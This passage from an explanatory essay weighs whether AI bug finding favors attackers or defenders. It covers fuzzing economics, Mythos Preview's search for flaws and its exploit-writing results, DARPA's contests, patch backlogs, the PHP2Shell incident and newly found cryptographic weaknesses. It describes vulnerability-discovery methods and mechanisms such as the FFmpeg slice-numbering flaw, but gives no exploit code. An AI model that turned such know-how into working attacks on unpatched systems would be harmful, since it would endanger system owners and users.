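Their exponent of 3 may also make fuzzing look easier to exhaust than it is, because it comes from fuzzers that mutate inputs without using coverage as a guide. For the coverage-guided fuzzers that Böhme and Falk tested, each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines, which corresponds to an α of about 1, right at the threshold.

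AI has some of a fuzzer's speed but searches more like a person. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, searched for bugs. The model studied past fixes to find similar bugs that developers had overlooked, and worked out from the code which input would break it. It found serious flaws in projects that had been running fuzzers for years.

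Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 for blocks that belong to no slice. But a frame with 65,536 slices includes one numbered 65,535, so FFmpeg can treat an empty position as part of that slice and write outside the memory it should use. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that adds more gets little sign that it is getting closer to the flaw, because a frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as one with 600. A model can instead detect, by reading the code, that 65,535 has two meanings. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to exploit.

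Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents suggests that AI could have a low exponent. PentesterLab reports that the cooperating agents found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, which would mean an α near zero, even lower than for people. But the rate can stay constant for as long as easy flaws are plentiful, so one experiment can't show whether the supply will last.

Chauvin is more optimistic that defenders can exhaust the supply of vulnerabilities. Fuzzing takes so much work to set up that defenders have used it on only part of their code, and attackers can use OSS-Fuzz's public coverage reports to find the parts it doesn't reach. AI needs far less setup, so defenders could search nearly all of their code for the first time. On this view, defenders will gain more in the long run than the history of fuzzing suggests.

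Chauvin guessed that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, had found 70 to 80 percent of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Chauvin reasoned that severe flaws are often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code. Chauvin made exceptions for a few kinds, including race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of events. If the guess is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code.

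In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if each side has independently found 75 of 100 flaws, the attacker has about 19 zero-days. That is past the peak of 25 but far from saturation. The figure of 75 is a guess, and it is hard to check because nobody knows how many flaws only a better model would find. In September, TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped find over 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, but Mythos may not have reviewed the code they were in.

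### Finding a flaw is not fixing it

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker can no longer use a flaw once the defender has found it. Real defenders also have to write a patch and get it installed. A simple extension, which is not in their paper, adds the share *f* of the defender's finds that the defender has actually fixed on the systems under attack. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can then use this many flaws:

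*A* × (1 − *f* × *D* / *N*)

The table compares the original model with a case in which defenders fix 60 percent of the flaws they find. Defenders already know about some of the flaws in the last column, so those are no longer zero-days, but an attacker can still use them to get in.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders fix every find | Usable if they fix 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
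| 10 | 9 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 |
| 90 | 9 | 41.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 40 |

If defenders fix 60 percent of the flaws they find, the attacker's supply peaks at about 42 flaws, when each side has found 83, and barely falls after that. If they fix half or fewer, the supply never falls, even as both sides get better at searching. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed, and users still have to install those patches.

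Lohn and Jackson identified installing patches as the slow step. About 80 percent of vulnerabilities have a patch by the day they become public, but it typically takes about 100 days for half of all machines to install it and, at that rate, about 130 days for 60 percent to do so. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, they estimated that the share of systems open to a working exploit peaks at 41 percent after 55 days. Writing patches instantly would lower that peak by about 13 percent, while installing them five times as fast would lower it by about 25 percent.

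AI also speeds up the attacker's next step, turning a flaw into an exploit. With fuzzing, people mostly did this themselves, but Mythos Preview can write working exploits itself. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities published in 2025 were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only around 240 to its list of flaws known to be under attack. Chauvin attributes most of this gap to attackers' lack of time, and AI would save them time.

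Writing exploits helps defenders check bug reports, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. But equal progress in writing exploits and patches would still favor attackers. Lohn and Jackson estimated that if writing both became instantaneous, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after 100 days than in 2022, because installing patches would take as long as before.

### Experts and prompts

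Using a fuzzer well takes expertise, which limited how many attackers could benefit. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability in a program. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a system remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

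A reliable repair still takes engineers who know the software. Tarreau wrote that reports to the Linux kernel's security list had grown from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

The same ease of use helps small projects that never had anyone to set up a fuzzer. AI can also do part of the repair. The Linux kernel documentation describes many AI tools as better at writing code than at evaluating it, and asks bug reporters to have their tool propose and test a fix. Maintainers still have to review the fix, but they don't have to write it from scratch.

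The computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson argue that neither guardrails on AI models nor automated patching is enough to counter attacks that cost less than a dollar, according to NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*. They want developers to build software from the start with memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors; sandboxing, which limits what a compromised program can reach; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that code behaves as specified.

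These defenses reduce the number of flaws, or the damage each one can do, so defenders have less to patch. They don't remove every flaw. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that runs virtual machines, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. The error was possible because code that controls hardware has to bypass some of the language's protections. The model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

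## Has AI bug finding borne the forecast out?

By late 2026, AI systems were finding thousands of vulnerabilities and could write patches for some, but maintainers had fixed only a small share of the vulnerabilities found. That fits the first part of Schneier's December 2018 forecast of a "dangerous ride" followed by safety.

### DARPA's two contests

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final of August 2016, machines competed without human help to find and patch flaws in software that the organizers had written for the contest. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, came first. As DARPA (2016) announced, it then became the first machine invited to the capture-the-flag tournament at the DEF CON hacker conference, where teams attack and defend software. Mayhem came last against the human teams.

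DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real software. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects. Seven competed in the August 2025 final. When Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote about autonomous hacking that October, they cited the 54 vulnerabilities the teams had found. The organizers had planted all 54, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

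The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C code and 12 in Java. CyberScoop reported that they patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C.

On average, a patch took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists, so $152 is not the price of a repaired flaw. The same slides list total spending of $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that the teams patched. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw, since seven teams were searching the same code.

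The contest is good evidence that AI can take a flaw from discovery to patch in under an hour, but weak evidence about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. The scoring favored teams that produced patches quickly, and nobody was trying to break in. Patches counted without maintainers having to review them or customers having to install them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

AI was also finding flaws outside contests. In November 2024, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and that the developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. Users therefore had nothing to patch, which is the outcome Schneier hoped for.

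Anthropic's Mythos Preview searched on a much larger scale, mostly in software already in use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the program the company launched with the model on April 7. The program gave early access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to be able to repair important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available.

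Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code in an isolated container and had the model search for a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. The researchers then assigned each copy of the model a different file, starting with the highest-rated, so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same bug. Each copy read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if the guess was right. A final copy checked each report and filtered out trivial bugs.

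The search found thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

Automated tests had run the line of code behind the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw five million times without catching it. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganized the code in 2010. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several other important flaws.

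The larger change was in writing exploits, a skill an attacker needs during the patch gap. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

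In another test, the models tried to crash programs from about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, and the researchers graded the crashes on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. AI companies may therefore find it hard to build a model that excels at repairing software but is poor at attacking it.

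### From discovery to repair

At the time of the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent. By November 2, it had reported many more, and the patched share had risen to 12 percent. Anthropic publishes the count for each stage, and these counts cover all its Claude models.

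| Stage | Findings as of November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reported findings, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, so they may include false alarms.

Findings first have to wait for human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. About three quarters of the candidates had reached neither an outside reviewer nor a maintainer. The outside firms judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real. If their sample was typical, most of the candidates still waiting are probably real too.

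The next delay is in patching by maintainers. Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic reported 3,491 more findings and learned of 532 more patches. The number of reported but unpatched findings nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

The final share of repaired flaws should be higher than 12 percent, because some reports were only days old in November. But 12 percent is far below the 77 percent for OSS-Fuzz bugs. It is also below the threshold in the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where better searching leaves attackers with fewer flaws only if defenders repair more than half.

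Maintainers seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. After Anthropic's first update, Techzine reported that they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, about 14 percent, compared with 6 percent of all reported flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Slower reporting would give them time to make careful repairs, but it would also leave more flaws unpatched for an attacker with a similar model to find.

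Keeping flaws secret until they are patched makes them harder to exploit, but it also makes the program hard to follow from outside. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks vulnerabilities, noted that the dashboard listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch. By November, the dashboard named many vulnerabilities, including some in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and LibreOffice.

### How long is the head start?

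Withholding a model helps defenders only until attackers have something comparable. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. The developer of an open-weight model can't watch how people use it or cut off an attacker's access.

Six to seven months after April 7 is early October to early November. If the estimate holds for Mythos Preview, attackers could have had a comparable model by the time maintainers had patched 12 percent of the findings reported to them. The estimate describes a general gap, so the actual date could be months earlier or later. Attackers with a strong model of their own would not have had to wait.

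Anthropic has tried to extend defenders' advantage by giving them more access than the general public. In October it expanded a program that lets qualifying security professionals use its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks. This helps organizations that have staff to apply for access and act on the results, but many of the most exposed organizations don't have those staff.

In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They added that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up for years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their call to use "the defenders' window" to make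 the digital world more secure. Some of the signatories sell AI models or security products, but their forecast is much the same as Schneier's in 2018, except that it includes a deadline.

It is difficult to tell how often attackers already use zero-days that AI found, because an exploit usually carries no sign of how its author discovered the flaw. The PHP2Shell flaws show how hard this is to establish even when thousands of specialists are watching.

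### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, writes that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, developed working exploits. The main flaw let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, adds that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem.

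The difficult step was therefore recognizing that a known bug was dangerous. Software projects have long lists of bugs that somebody once judged harmless, and AI lets attackers and defenders recheck them with little effort.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates of the repair. The security team opened its advisory, the formal record of the main flaw, on August 27, and a developer proposed a fix on September 25. The final version, dated October 18, changed 390 files. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, worked to get patches to the largest web hosts before the public release, which was then planned for October 22.

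News of the flaws leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release, when an anonymous post and a screenshot of an exploit tool circulated online and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to October 21. Whittaker concluded that the embargo had largely held, while Daubois wrote that it broke in several places at once, but they were describing different parts of the same eight weeks. The embargo lasted long enough for large hosts to prepare, but everyone else relied on rumors for the last day. The most widely repeated advice was to turn off a setting that affected only the second, separate flaw.

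At least one attacker had moved sooner. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) credits Amazon with spotting them. Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. If they found the flaws independently, attackers and defenders discovered the same old flaws within months of each other, a clear case of discovery overlap. If they stole the details, the case instead shows the difficulty of keeping a flaw secret when many people know about it. There is no evidence in either case that the attackers used AI.

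Mass attempts to exploit the flaws began soon after the patches came out, so most website owners had hours at best to install them. But many of the attempts probably failed. Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote in the second week that attackers had exploited the flaws on decoy servers, but that there was still no evidence of any breach. The exploits circulating publicly didn't appear to work, and the firms with working ones had not released them.

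Other reports were worse. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in attacks that hit four countries. Two days later, Whittaker observed that the expected wave of mass hacks had not come, which is compatible with a few targeted break-ins of this kind. The following week, Ferreira's article ran under a headline about a new exploit ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted.

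Whittaker credited the limited damage to early patching by large hosts and to the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. Which mattered more is relevant to the forecast, because defenders can coordinate patches again, but difficulty will protect them less as AI gets better at writing exploits.

Many systems remained exposed after October. The PHP team released patches for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Daubois traced the main mistake to code in version 5.3. Many servers run outdated copies of PHP that had no official patch, though nobody had publicly shown a working exploit for the oldest versions. InfoQ reported that even operators with a patch available spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, network storage and business appliances, the kind of equipment Schneier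 worried about in 2018. These devices are a lower priority as long as they can't be reached from the internet.

The first patch also left servers open to attack. On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another flaw that let attackers run code on a server. As with the incomplete patches behind many earlier zero-days, administrators who had updated promptly had to update again. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation told Reuters that it was receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stayed about the same.

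### Flaws in cryptography

Developers can usually fix a software flaw by changing one program, but a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every program that uses it, and the algorithm has to be replaced everywhere. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

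The next findings did concern cryptography in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

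A mathematical weakness can take away the advantage that long keys give defenders, because it lets an attacker skip most of the guessing. In the worst case, lengthening the key does not help. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so other laboratories may find them too. Both companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

Defenders have a replacement ready in the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These standards rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses do not affect them. The US government urged organizations to adopt them faster, and Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) records the support of eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

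Installing the replacement is still slow. Two computers can use a new algorithm together only if both support it, so an organization depends on its suppliers and customers as well as its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their migration several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Organizations with old equipment and small technical teams will probably take longer.

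Migration also can't protect messages already sent. If any of the weak algorithms kept those messages secret, an attacker who recorded them years ago may eventually be able to read them.
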